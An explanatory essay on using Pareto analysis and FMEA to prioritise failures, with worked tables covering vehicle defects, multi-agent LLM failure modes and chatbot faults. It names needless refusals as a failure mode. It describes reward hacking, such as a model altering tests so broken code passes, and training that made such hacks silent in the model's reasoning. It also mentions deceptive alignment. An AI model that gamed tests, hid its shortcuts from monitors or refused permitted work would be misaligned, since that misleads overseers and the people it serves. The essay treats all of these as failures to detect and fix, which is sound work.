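# Pareto analysis for choosing which AI failures to fix first, and the growing problems it leaves out

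## What Pareto analysis is and how it is done

Pareto analysis is a common way to decide which problems to fix first. It ranks categories of problem from largest to smallest, and effort goes first to the few that make up most of the total. A company that offers an AI system to the public usually has to choose an order because it knows of more faults than it has the engineers, time and computing power to repair at once. A chatbot may invent a citation, refuse a harmless request or give wrong advice about a medicine. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for someone, may delete files that nobody asked it to delete.

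Engineers call each distinct way a system goes wrong a *failure mode*. Inventing a citation is one, and acting without permission is another. The *frequency* of a failure mode is how often it occurs per unit of use, such as per million conversations. Its *severity* is how much harm one occurrence does. The simplest Pareto analysis only counts occurrences, so rare problems with catastrophic effects do not get priority, as the University of Birmingham notes in a guide to managing change in social care.

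A count also describes only one moment, or one period such as a week or a quarter. Two failure modes with the same count today get the same rank, even if one has been steady for years and the other did not exist last month. At least one engineering manual lists this as a drawback of the method. How much it matters depends on how quickly the problems grow and how long a repair takes. It probably doesn't matter much for worn tyres, but that is less obvious for AI systems, which change from month to month.

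### Where the method comes from

The method grew out of factory quality control, especially the work of Joseph Juran (1904–2008), an American engineer who wrote and taught about management for most of his career. In *The Non-Pareto Principle; Mea Culpa* (1974), Juran recalled that as a young engineer in the mid-1920s, he listed defects in order of frequency and noticed that a few types accounted for most of the defectiveness. He added that many others had noticed this before him. Over the next decade, he saw the same pattern in employee absences and in the causes of car accidents.

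Juran later named the general pattern "Pareto's principle", when he needed a short name for it while preparing the first edition of his *Quality Control Handbook* (1951). The name came from a visit he had made to General Motors in the late 1930s. There he broke a cipher that some managers had devised and thought unbreakable, which got him into offices that had been closed to him, including that of Merle Hale, who ran the company's executive salary programme. Hale had compared the executives' salaries with a mathematical model by Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian economist who studied the unequal distribution of wealth, and had found a surprisingly close fit.

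By 1974 Juran had concluded that the name was wrong. After the quality specialist Dorian Shainin and others challenged it, he looked up what Pareto had actually written, which he admitted he should have done at the start. Pareto's work had stayed within economics, and Pareto had not meant his models for other fields. As far as Juran knew, he himself had been the first to put the general principle in writing. He observed with some resignation that his confession had changed nothing, and the method still carries Pareto's name. In that essay he stated the principle without percentages, writing that a "relative few" contributors account for "the bulk" of an effect. The figures 80 and 20, which many people now take to be the principle, are a rule of thumb.

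In the same essay, Juran also corrected the name he had given to the cumulative curves in his handbook. He had labelled two of them, one for wealth and one for quality losses, with Pareto's name, but now credited Max Otto Lorenz, who had published a way of drawing the concentration of wealth in 1904–05. A modern Lorenz curve usually plots people's cumulative share of wealth against their cumulative share of the population, counting from poorest to richest. If everyone owned the same amount, the line would be a straight diagonal. The further it sags below the diagonal, the more of the wealth belongs to a few people. In quality control, the largest category comes first instead, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens. The steeper the early part, the more concentrated the problem is.

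It is uncertain who first put the sorted bars and the running total on one chart. In *Who Invented the Pareto Chart?*, Arthur (2019) made a case for Kaoru Ishikawa, the Japanese quality engineer, based on clear examples in a 1986 book. That evidence is thin, and a reader replied that the 1974 edition of Juran's handbook already contained such a chart, of weaving defects.

Juran called the two groups the "vital few and trivial many", a phrase he put into print in 1954. He later changed "trivial many" to "useful many", but this did not change how people treat the small categories. The SAS Institute (1999), a maker of statistical software, explained in its documentation that "trivial" is the wrong word because all problems merit attention.

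### The steps

A detailed set of instructions comes from British defence engineering. The Safety and Reliability Society's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* (2012) is a reference work for the UK Ministry of Defence and its suppliers on keeping equipment in working order; "R&M" stands for reliability and maintainability. The Ministry of Defence (2016) recommended it by name as best practice. One of its chapters, the Safety and Reliability Society's *Pareto Analysis*, gives ten steps. (The chapter also credits Pareto with a general rule about "any series of elements to be controlled", which is just the sort of embroidery that Juran complained about.)

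In the first three steps, before counting anything, the analyst decides what the chart is for and what type of category to use, picks the most suitable measure, and, if the list of categories is long, groups them into a workable number. The analyst can split these groups again later. In the next two steps, the analyst lists each category with its count and sorts the list from largest to smallest.

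In the other five steps, the analyst draws the chart. The left-hand axis runs from zero to a round number at or just above the total of all the counts. The bars are of equal width and appear in order from left to right. The analyst then plots a curve of the running total over the bars, starting with the first count, then the first plus the second, and so on. Finally, the analyst draws a line from 80% of the total across to the curve and down to the horizontal axis. Categories to the left of the line are the important causes, and the rest are less important.

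The first three steps require most of the judgement. According to IEEE's *Pareto analysis*, an overview by the international engineers' association, the choice of measure changes which causes look most significant, so analysts often chart the same data by several measures, such as number of defects, cost, downtime or customer complaints, before they set priorities.

The choice of category matters as much. Goldman's *Pareto Principle (80/20 Rule) & Pareto Analysis Guide*, published by the consultancy that Juran founded, describes a semiconductor plant where a first Pareto analysis showed that certain operators spent 59% of their time straightening bent leads, the metal legs of a chip. The team now knew what was wrong but not what to change, so it inspected every circuit before and after each of seven process steps and ranked the steps by how many leads were bent there. Three steps accounted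 for 75% of the damage. A simple change to the design of the test equipment then greatly reduced the number of bent leads and raised productivity by 40%.

In another of Goldman's cases, a medical centre surveyed its patients about 23 likely causes of dissatisfaction. The staff expected time in the waiting room to come first, but it came fourth. The leading cause was difficulty reaching a doctor by telephone. The best argument for the method is probably that counting is an easy way to check whether people who work with a system every day are right about its worst faults.

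### A worked example: 845 defects

The Safety and Reliability Society illustrates the steps with a support officer who has to deal with 845 product defects, evidently from vehicles, sorted into nine categories. The counts and running totals below are the Society's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Category | Defects | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel system | 320 | 320 | 37.9% |
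| Suspension | 210 | 530 | 62.7% |
| Tyres | 92 | 622 | 73.6% |
| Driver error | 75 | 697 | 82.5% |
| Engine | 60 | 757 | 89.6% |
| Air system | 53 | 810 | 95.9% |
| Software | 18 | 828 | 98.0% |
| Hydraulics | 13 | 841 | 99.5% |
| Others | 4 | 845 | 100% |

Eighty per cent of the 845 defects is 676. The three largest categories total 622, which is too few, and the fourth brings the total to 697. The vital few are therefore the fuel system, suspension, tyres and driver error, which make up four of the nine categories, or 44%. The two largest categories, the closest match to the top 20%, account for 63% of the defects. The Society states that the numbers need not be exactly 20 and 80, since the purpose is to find the categories that account for the majority of the results.

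The pattern is still there, but it is milder than the slogan suggests. If the nine categories were equal, each would hold about 94 defects and the running total would rise in a straight line. Instead, the first category holds more than three times that number, and the last three together hold 35. In a more concentrated example from Goldman, a team counted errors for a week on an order form with 18 items. Four items produced 29%, 25%, 21% and 11% of the errors, so 22% of the items accounted for 86% of the errors.

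Where to cut is partly a matter of judgment. The Balanced Scorecard Institute's training module *Pareto Chart* has no fixed percentage. Instead, the analyst looks for a break point, where the slope of the running total changes markedly. In the Society's data, the first clear break comes after suspension, where the counts drop from 210 to 92. A cut there would leave two categories in the vital few instead of four. A cut at another break, after the air system, where the counts drop from 53 to 18, would leave six. For charts without a clear break, Juran spoke of an "awkward zone" between the vital few and the rest. Tyres and driver error are arguably in it. The fuel system should clearly come first, but whether driver error deserves a team this quarter depends on the choice of 80% as the cutoff.

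Sometimes all the bars are of similar height. Goldman advises the team to then classify the problem another way, such as by time of day or place of work, and expects that it "will almost certainly find" a classification that yields a vital few. This is reasonable practical advice, because a concentrated cause is easier to remove than a diffuse one. But it is weak evidence for a universal principle, because a team that tries enough classifications will find a lopsided one by chance. The Balanced Scorecard Institute cautions that the pattern does not always hold. A team can draw the chart for any set of categories, even if no small group of them dominates.

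Eight of the table's nine categories could be parts of the vehicle or miscellaneous defects, but the ninth, driver error, is a cause. If a driver neglects the tyres, the resulting defect fits under both tyres and driver error, and the count for each depends on which heading the officer prefers. The two counts differ by seventeen defects, so a modest change in how the workshop classifies defects could reverse their order without any change in the vehicles.

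### The drawbacks and the advice on reviews

The Safety and Reliability Society lists three drawbacks of Pareto analysis. It can leave out "possibly important problems which may be small initially, but which grow with time". People may also not understand how best to apply it to a particular problem, or may choose the wrong category of data.

The last two are mistakes in using the method, which training and care can correct. But an analyst who carries out all ten steps correctly will still leave out the growing problem, because none of the steps involves a date. Software, for example, accounts for 18 of the 845 defects and ranks seventh whether those 18 come from an old fault that is disappearing or a new one that is just starting.

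In the order-form example, Goldman recommends that the team take the other 14 items off its agenda "for the time being", unless one simple remedy would deal with them as a group. Elsewhere, the guide explains that small causes each contribute so little that working on them is not worthwhile. This seems right for order forms. A box that few people fill in wrongly this week will probably cause few errors next month as well, and the team can come back to it. If a problem is growing, the effect of postponing it depends on how long "the time being" lasts, and Goldman sets no limit.

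The warning about growth comes from the Society's manual. There is no good reason to credit it to Juran, whose 1974 essay contains no such warning. Goldman's guide doesn't contain one either. The Society gives the warning in a single clause that a reader could easily miss, with no example of a small problem that grew and no way to tell such problems from the many that stay small.

The same chapter offers a partial remedy in its further considerations. The Society calls for regular reviews of the chart to track who has solved which problems and to identify "what new failures have come over the horizon" and need immediate attention. IEEE describes a similar routine, in which each cycle of improvement addresses the new leading causes that emerge once a team has reduced the old ones.

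In such reviews, a category can climb the chart either because it has grown or because one above it has shrunk. Suppose the support officer's team eliminated every fuel-system defect and nothing else changed. The total would fall to 525 and the 80% line to 420. Suspension, tyres and driver error would add up to 377, so the engine, with its 60 defects, would join the vital few even though engines had become no less reliable. The only way to tell whether a category has grown or just moved up is to compare the counts with the amount of use.

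The Society also advises the analyst to break up the "other" category if it holds more than 25% of the total. In the example, an officer who drew only the three tallest bars and pooled the rest would have 223 defects under "other", or 26%, and would have to divide them again. The rule is a sensible guard against lazy sorting but a weak one against growth, because a new kind of failure has no bar of its own and will usually be counted under "other" first. In the example, "others" holds 4 defects. If the remaining categories held steady at 841, it could rise to 280, seventy times its present size and second only to the fuel system, before it passed the 25% mark. An attentive officer would notice the growth long before then, but by comparing successive charts rather than by applying the rule.

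The Society does not specify how often to make that comparison. Once a year may well be enough for suspension and tyres, where wear and design change slowly, but a failure mode that doubled every month would grow about four thousand times between yearly charts.

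## Counting the failures of an AI system

A workshop learns of a faulty fuel system when someone brings the vehicle in, but a user may never notice that a chatbot has invented a citation. A team therefore has to find such failures before it can rank them, usually by reading what the system wrote. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind chatbots, call this routine *error analysis*. It is close to Pareto analysis because it ends with a count for each category.

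### Error analysis by hand

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call error analysis the most important activity in evaluating an AI product. A team begins by collecting traces, which are records of what a user asked and what the system did in response. The traces should represent real use, but a team with no users yet can start with synthetic ones.

Next, someone reads the traces and writes a free-form note about what went wrong in each. Husain and Shankar call this *open coding*, a term from qualitative social research. The reader should be an expert in the subject, and ideally a single "benevolent dictator" with the final word, to avoid arguments about what counts as a failure. They recommend reading at least 30 traces before looking at an AI agent's suggestions. They also advise beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, because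 early errors cause later ones. For example, if a travel assistant misreads a date and therefore books the wrong flight and emails the wrong itinerary, the misread date is the error to fix.

The reader then groups the notes into categories and counts the failures in each, a step called *axial coding* that an LLM can help with. After the first 30 traces, an agent searches the rest for likely examples of the failures described so far, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. The reader continues until they find no new kinds of failure in new traces and no reason to change the existing ones, a point known as *saturation*. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of about 100 varied traces and advise teams to repeat the process often.

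This is a good way to discover categories, but it can distort their counts. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 500 needless refusals and 50 invented citations. A random sample of 100 would contain about five refusals and probably no invented citations. But once the reader has described an invented citation, the agent will look for more, and it might return 20 examples of each failure. The two categories would then look equally large, although needless refusals are ten times as common. A team that wants a ranking should probably use the selected traces to settle its categories, then count the failures in a fresh random sample. Even saturation gives no evidence about failures too rare to appear in a hundred traces. Husain and Shankar mainly aim to help teams decide which automatic tests to write, and a rough count is often enough for that.

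### Error analysis by machine

Reading through failures is slow, so Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model for most of it in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. ErrorMap is their method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error types it produced. They applied the method to wrong answers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models.

For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the question, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer would need, checks the wrong answer against each item with a supporting quotation, picks out the first major error and gives it a short label. In the second stage, a model reads the labels in batches, drafts categories, revises them as more batches come in and reviews the final list. It then assigns every error to a category and can repeat the procedure inside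 each category to make finer ones. The two stages correspond closely to open and axial coding, except that no expert in the subject reads the answers.

ErrorAtlas covers 83 models on 35 datasets. It groups a sample of about a tenth of each model's failures, around 7,000 in all, into 17 categories. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by missing required elements and then computation errors.

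The second-ranked category was, surprisingly, missing required elements. These are things that the question asked for and the answer left out, such as one part of a two-part question or a constraint that the model ignored. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that earlier research had hardly discussed this category, outside work on document retrieval. Factual errors, which include the much-studied problem of fabrication, ranked eleventh. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH and GPQA, the researchers found that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. Many were omissions or slips in arithmetic or counting. A developer who trusted the benchmarks' reputation and worked only on reasoning would have overlooked these errors.

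The categories covered 95.2% of the errors, but it is harder to say how accurately the errors were sorted. To test this, the team showed a judge model an error with its assigned category and another category chosen at random, and asked which fitted better. The judge chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This suggests that gross mistakes are uncommon, but a random alternative is usually easy to reject. Errors that could fit either of two similar categories, such as "logical reasoning error" and "incomplete reasoning", are harder to sort, and the ranking depends on where they are placed.

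### A Pareto table for multi-agent failures

Neither method guarantees that a few categories will dominate. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains one published count that is detailed enough to check. A multi-agent system divides a task among several LLMs, so that one might plan a program, another write it and another check it. For the paper, expert annotators read traces from seven such systems and added, merged, split and redefined failure modes until they largely agreed. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. Cemri and colleagues then applied it to 1,642 traces.

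The table below lists their figures in Pareto order. The shares add up to 100%, so each is a share of all recorded failures, not of all runs.

| Failure mode | Share | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats steps already done | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | 41.3% |
| Disobeys the task specification | 11.8% | 53.1% |
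| Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | 62.2% |
| Verifies partly or not at all | 8.2% | 70.4% |
| Drifts from the task | 7.4% | 77.8% |
| Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | 84.6% |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | 90.8% |
| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | 93.6% |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | 97.7% |
| Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% | 99.2% |
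| Withholds information | 0.8% | 100% |

The failures are not concentrated in a vital few modes. The running total passes 80% only at the eighth mode, more than halfway down the list. The three largest modes, roughly the top 20%, account for 41% of failures. The only clear break comes after the ninth mode, where the share falls from 6.2% to 2.8%, and a cut there would keep nine modes. Sorting the modes into three broad groups doesn't isolate a vital few either. System design issues account for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%, so it takes all three groups to reach 80%.

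The table identifies five modes that can probably wait, if frequency is all that matters, but it gives little guidance on where to start. Eliminating repeated steps would remove 15.7% of failures, and eliminating disobedience to the task specification would remove 11.8%. If the repair took three weeks for repeated steps and two for disobedience, repairing disobedience would remove more failures per week of work, 5.9 percentage points against 5.2. In the vehicle example, by contrast, the fuel system had more than four times as many defects as driver error, so the repair for driver error would have to be more than four times as quick to come first. When the bars are nearly level, the order depends on how long each repair takes, which a Pareto chart does not show.

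Small differences in such a table may not mean much. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of the same count, based on just over 200 traces, which put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%. The groups are in the same order in both versions, but the middle group's share changed by more than four points, while neighbouring entries in the top nine are all less than three points apart.

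Goldman's advice for a flat chart was to classify the problem another way, and with AI systems the obvious way is to chart each system separately. Suppose 80 of system A's 100 failures are repeated steps and 20 are early stops, while system B has the reverse. Each system has an obvious first priority, but the pooled chart shows 100 of each failure. Cemri and colleagues found that failure profiles did differ between systems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which covers 3,211 failed runs, reports that in a setting called LiveCodeAgent, 27.9% of cases involved mishandled edge cases (unusual inputs that a program must still deal with), against a comparison rate of 3.0%. Failures also vary with the underlying model. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned empty answers when uncertain, while other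 models failed in different ways. The flat MAST table is therefore a poor reason for a developer with one product to skip the analysis, and a better reason not to adopt priorities based on other systems.

### Splitting and merging

Even for a single system, the ranking of failures depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Suppose a team has recorded 100 failures of a chatbot and considers three ways of grouping them.

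| Original categories | Both kinds of false statement merged | Refusals split by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals: 34 | False statements: 46 | Invented citations: 25 |
| Invented citations: 25 | Needless refusals: 34 | Wrong figures: 21 |
| Wrong figures: 21 | Ignored instructions: 20 | Ignored instructions: 20 |
| Ignored instructions: 20 | | Medical refusals: 18 |
| | | Legal refusals: 16 |

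The chatbot's behaviour is the same in all three columns, but needless refusals come first in the original list, second after the merger, and last once the team splits them by subject. A team that already wanted to work on refusals, or to avoid working on them, could choose the categories that gave it the ranking it wanted, without changing any records.

Merging or splitting categories can also change the ranking in published counts. MAST has two modes for bad verification, one for checking incorrectly and one for checking partly or not at all. Merged, they would make up 17.3% of failures and rank above repeated steps. But an analyst could just as well merge "does not recognise when to stop" with "stops too early", since in both cases the system misjudges when it has finished. That category would hold 18.6% and rank first. For MMLU-Pro, the benchmark's creators sorted GPT-4o's mistakes by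 hand into reasoning errors (39%), lack of specific knowledge (35%), calculation errors (12%), misunderstood questions (4%) and other errors (10%). Splitting the reasoning errors evenly in two would put lack of knowledge first. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on the same benchmark and got a similar distribution overall, but with two categories in place of one of the manual ones.

The best rule is probably to put two failures in the same category if one repair would remove both. A chatbot's refusals of medical and legal questions belong together if one overcautious instruction causes both, but not if the medical refusals come from a separate filter. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes a classification by Greyling that takes this approach, sorting agent failures by the layer of the harness (the software around the model) in which an engineer would have to make the repair.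 But a team often doesn't know the repair until it has investigated the failure, and it is using the chart to decide what to investigate. The first chart is therefore provisional, and a team should be suspicious of a ranking that changes when it moves one boundary between categories.

The number of labels per run also matters. ErrorMap records only the first major error, and Husain and Shankar recommend that beginners do the same. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* allows several labels per run. It labels 42.9% of the failed runs with failures of moderation or hierarchy, and 33.2% with one kind of failure to recover. It concludes that isolated early mistakes matter less in these systems than failures to repair, verify and agree. A count of first errors would tend to miss those failures, since a system can only fail to repair a mistake after making one. Recording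 only the first error seems right for a short answer to a single question, but much more doubtful for an agent that works for hours and has many chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

When a run can have several labels, though, the most common fault may not be the best one to fix first. In 100 failed runs, for example, fault A might appear in 60 and fault B in 50. If 45 of the runs with fault A also contain another fatal fault, fixing A alone rescues only 15 runs. If only 10 of the runs with fault B contain another, fixing B alone rescues 40.

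A run can also succeed despite containing a failure mode, for example when an agent repeats a step and only loses some time. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to compare successful and failed runs of an investigating agent, and found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task, although incorrect verification is only fifth in the table above. A team can check which modes predict failure by also counting each mode in its successful runs, which takes little extra work.

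### Failures per million uses

A count of failures also needs a denominator. Suppose a chatbot produces 200 needless refusals in a week with 2 million conversations, and 300 in a later week with 6 million. The count has risen by half, but the frequency has fallen from 100 to 50 per million conversations. Both figures are useful. The count shows how many people had a bad experience, which is what matters when choosing between two repairs this week. The frequency shows whether the chatbot itself is getting better or worse, and in this case it is clearly getting better. (Whether a change in frequency is more than chance is a separate statistical question.)

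The right denominator for a failure rate is sometimes the number of relevant conversations rather than the total. Suppose that 1 million conversations contain 400 invented citations and 40 wrong medicine doses. If users asked for sources in 400,000 of those conversations, the chatbot invented 1,000 citations per million relevant conversations. If only 20,000 were about doses, it gave 2,000 wrong doses per million relevant conversations. The chatbot is therefore less reliable on doses than on citations, although the raw count for doses is a tenth as large. If the company starts selling the chatbot to hospitals, it will need these rates, rather than the raw counts, to predict what happens. For agents, it may be better to count failures per task or per action than per conversation, since a longer task offers more opportunities for failure.

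Published distributions often lack a denominator that a developer could use. MAST's percentages are shares of failures, so they would stay the same if every system became ten times as reliable and all 14 modes shrank in proportion. The order in ErrorAtlas depends partly on the choice of 35 datasets, since more mathematics tests would presumably have produced more computation errors. Weaker models also contribute more to it, because the team sampled in proportion to each model's errors. That design is sensible for a general catalogue of failures, but a chatbot's users don't bring it the same mix of tasks as a benchmark collection. A developer who wants to know how often its own users encounter each failure has to count in its own traffic.

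### Failures that nobody sees

All of these counts include only the failures that a person or program detected, and the share detected differs greatly between failure modes. A user notices a refusal at once but may have no way of recognising a wrong fact. Suppose a chatbot makes 300 needless refusals and 1,000 factual errors in a week, and users report 90% of the refusals and 10% of the errors. The company receives 270 complaints about refusals and 100 about facts, so its Pareto chart ranks refusals first even though factual errors are more than three times as common.

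Automatic detection helps but has limits. In *MAESTRO*, faulty runs often finished without any error signal, so a log of crashes would have missed them. Three additional judge models received the same final answers, along with the correct answers, and disagreed about the kind of failure. A team can estimate how much its usual detection misses by having experts check a random sample of unflagged traces. This is tedious and works only for failures that an expert can recognise in the trace.

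Detection can also get worse while a team is trying to fix the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on that model, including such a case. It involves *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention a planned shortcut there, so a monitor can look for it. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

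Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of hacks that were silent, or not mentioned in the model's reasoning, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

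If the 26% increase fairly measures the hacks themselves, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase, and hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to about 80. That drop is much smaller than 61%, probably because the 61% figure counts words, and a model can briefly mention a shortcut that it used to discuss at length.

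Suppose a team estimated reward hacking by searching for those words, and began with 100 detections a week, compared with 60 formatting errors, the next most common problem. After the training, detections would fall to 39 a week and reward hacking would drop to second place. The team might reasonably move its engineers to formatting, even though hacking had become more common. The training run was small, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large one. But in a run of any size, penalizing the evidence of a failure can remove the evidence without fixing the failure.

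### Where counting works

Counting works best for failures that are common, easy to recognise and equally likely to happen whether or not anyone is looking for them. Formatting errors, missing fields in a form and calls to a tool that doesn't exist are good examples. A program can check every answer for them at almost no cost, and people will rarely disagree about whether one has occurred. Needless refusals and invented citations take more work to count, since someone has to judge whether the request was harmless or look up the source, but a few hundred randomly chosen conversations will give a usable estimate if the failures are reasonably frequent. For a product with a new prompt and a backlog of complaints, an afternoon of reading and sorting may well be the most useful thing a team can do.

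The ranking is much less reliable when only an expert could spot the failure, or when the team relies mainly on the model's own account of what it did. For reward hacking, a team has to examine the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. In Google's run, the problem would have appeared to be going away if the reasoning had been the only evidence.

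## How severity changes the ranking

A Pareto chart can rank failures by harm instead of by count. For an AI product, the most useful measure is usually the *harm rate*, the expected harm from a failure mode over a week or a quarter. A team calculates it by multiplying the failure's frequency, its severity, and the amount of use.

Suppose a chatbot has 2 million conversations a week and three known failure modes. The dollar figures are invented, and each is the average total harm that one occurrence does to everyone affected.

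| Failure mode | Per million conversations | Per week | Harm per occurrence | Harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | 500 | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Invented citations | 100 | 200 | $10 | $2,000 |
| Wrong medicine doses | 2 | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

Ranking the same week's failures by harm instead of count reverses their order. Refusals make up 83% of occurrences, so they alone are the vital few on a chart of counts. On a chart of harm, wrong doses make up 73% of the total and invented citations bring the cumulative share to 91%, so those two are the vital few and refusals are no longer among them.

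The second chart is only as accurate as its severity figures, which are harder to obtain than counts. Wrong doses rank first if they do more than $500 of harm on average, and last if they do less than $250. That average may be hard to estimate even with good records. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, and point out that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic. Suppose one in every 5,000 wrong doses kills someone and the rest do no harm because the user notices the mistake. If the company values a death at $10 million, the average harm is $2,000. But a team that reviewed all 208 wrong doses from a full year would have a 96% chance of finding no deaths, and could easily conclude that wrong doses do no harm.

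The ranking also depends on whose harm the company counts. If it measured severity by its own losses from refunds and cancelled subscriptions, refusals might well return to the top, because users cancel when refusals annoy them but not over a false citation they never discover.

### Scoring failures before they happen

Engineers often have to set priorities before a product has any records of failure. To do this, they use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which lists possible failures and assigns each a priority. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, the idea dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. A team from several departments goes through a design or process part by part, writing down what could go wrong, why, what would follow,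 and what already prevents or detects the problem.

Pan and colleagues drew up such a list for AI systems. One row covers unsafe actions by an agent. The causes include ambiguous operating procedures, excessive permissions and having no way to undo an action. An attempt to run a destructive command is a warning sign. The controls include giving the agent only the permissions it needs and asking a person to confirm.

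An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so the team needs a way to rank them. Traditionally, it scores each row from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Severity runs from an effect that nobody notices to a danger to life.
- Occurrence runs from a cause that practically never arises to one that arises all the time.
- Detection runs from a problem that the team is almost certain to catch to one that it has no means of catching. A high score is therefore bad.

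The product of the three scores is the *risk priority number*, or RPN, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. The team works on the failures with the highest RPNs first, and some teams plot the RPNs on a Pareto chart.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent can fail in two ways. It can scramble the layout of a report, which wastes a minute of a nurse's time, or it can switch off an alarm, and a patient dies. A team might score these failures as follows.

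| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled report | 3 | 7 | 7 | 147 |
| Alarm switched off | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |

The scrambled report ranks first because its RPN is higher, even if the death does more harm overall. Suppose that each extra point of severity or occurrence stands for a tenfold increase. If a scrambled report costs $1 and happens 1,000 times per million tasks, it does $1,000 of harm per million tasks. The death is then ten million times as costly, at $10 million, and happens 100,000 times less often, at one per 100 million tasks. It does $100,000 of harm per million tasks, a hundred times as much as the scrambled reports.

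In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, the statistician Wheeler (2011) called the RPN "nonsense squared" because it multiplies *ordinal* scores, which show the order of things but not how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication only makes sense for quantities with equal steps and a true zero, such as dollars or kilograms.

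The 1,000 combinations of scores yield only 120 different RPNs, and up to 24 combinations share the same one. Fifteen combinations have an RPN of 360, higher than 86% of all combinations. By the car industry's scoring tables, one of the fifteen is a hazardous fault that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, though engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it during design. Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but impossible to catch at that stage. Wheeler's objection doesn't apply to the harm rate, provided severity is a real estimate of cost. A reader of his column suggested a similar calculation for FMEA, multiplying the dollar cost of a failure by the probabilities that it occurs and that nobody detects it.

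Wheeler's remedy was to score each scale from 1 to 5 and write the scores side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. Sorting the codes ranks failures by severity, then by occurrence among those of equal severity, then by detection. This is logically sound, but it gives severity absolute precedence. A failure coded 511 always comes before one coded 455, although the first is very unlikely and easy to catch, while the second is nearly as harmful, happens constantly and is impossible to detect. An AI team can imagine any number of improbable disasters, so if it followed this ranking, it could spend all its time on them before it reached a failure that was hurting people every day.

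### What the car industry put in place of the RPN

In June 2019, the American car industry association AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (VDA QMC, 2023), from the VDA's quality centre, places the rating in the fifth of the handbook's seven steps, after the team analyses the failures and before it chooses remedies.

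The team still scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but instead of multiplying the scores, it looks up the combination in a table that gives a priority of high, medium or low. Severity has the most influence, then occurrence, then detection. The team must act on a high priority or record a strong justification for not acting. It should do the same for a medium priority, and may leave a low one alone. In the hospital example, the fatal failure rates high and the scrambled report rates low.

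Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated sets of scores, with an RPN of 100 as the threshold for action. The RPN reached the threshold in 5,141 cases, while only 3,199 had a high Action Priority. However, 249 of those 3,199 had an RPN below 100, so a team that relied on the threshold would have missed them. The simulation used each score from 1 to 10 equally often, which wouldn't happen with a real product, so the proportions don't apply in practice. But the results do show that the two methods differ in which failures they flag as well as how many.

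The table always gives a low priority to a failure with an occurrence score of 1, even if its severity is 10 and nobody could detect it. This is sensible for a part that physically cannot be fitted the wrong way round, but less sensible for an AI failure that scores 1 only because nobody has seen it yet.

This would matter a great deal for deceptive alignment, where an AI system appears to share its developers' aims but is pursuing others. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detecting it as extremely low, and conclude that its extreme score justifies a large investment. If those ratings became scores of 10, 2 and 10, the RPN would be 200, a fifth of the maximum and less than that of a middling failure with scores of 5, 7 and 6. The Action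 Priority would be high, but it would fall to low if the team scored the occurrence as 1 instead of 2, and nobody has been able to measure how often deceptive alignment occurs.

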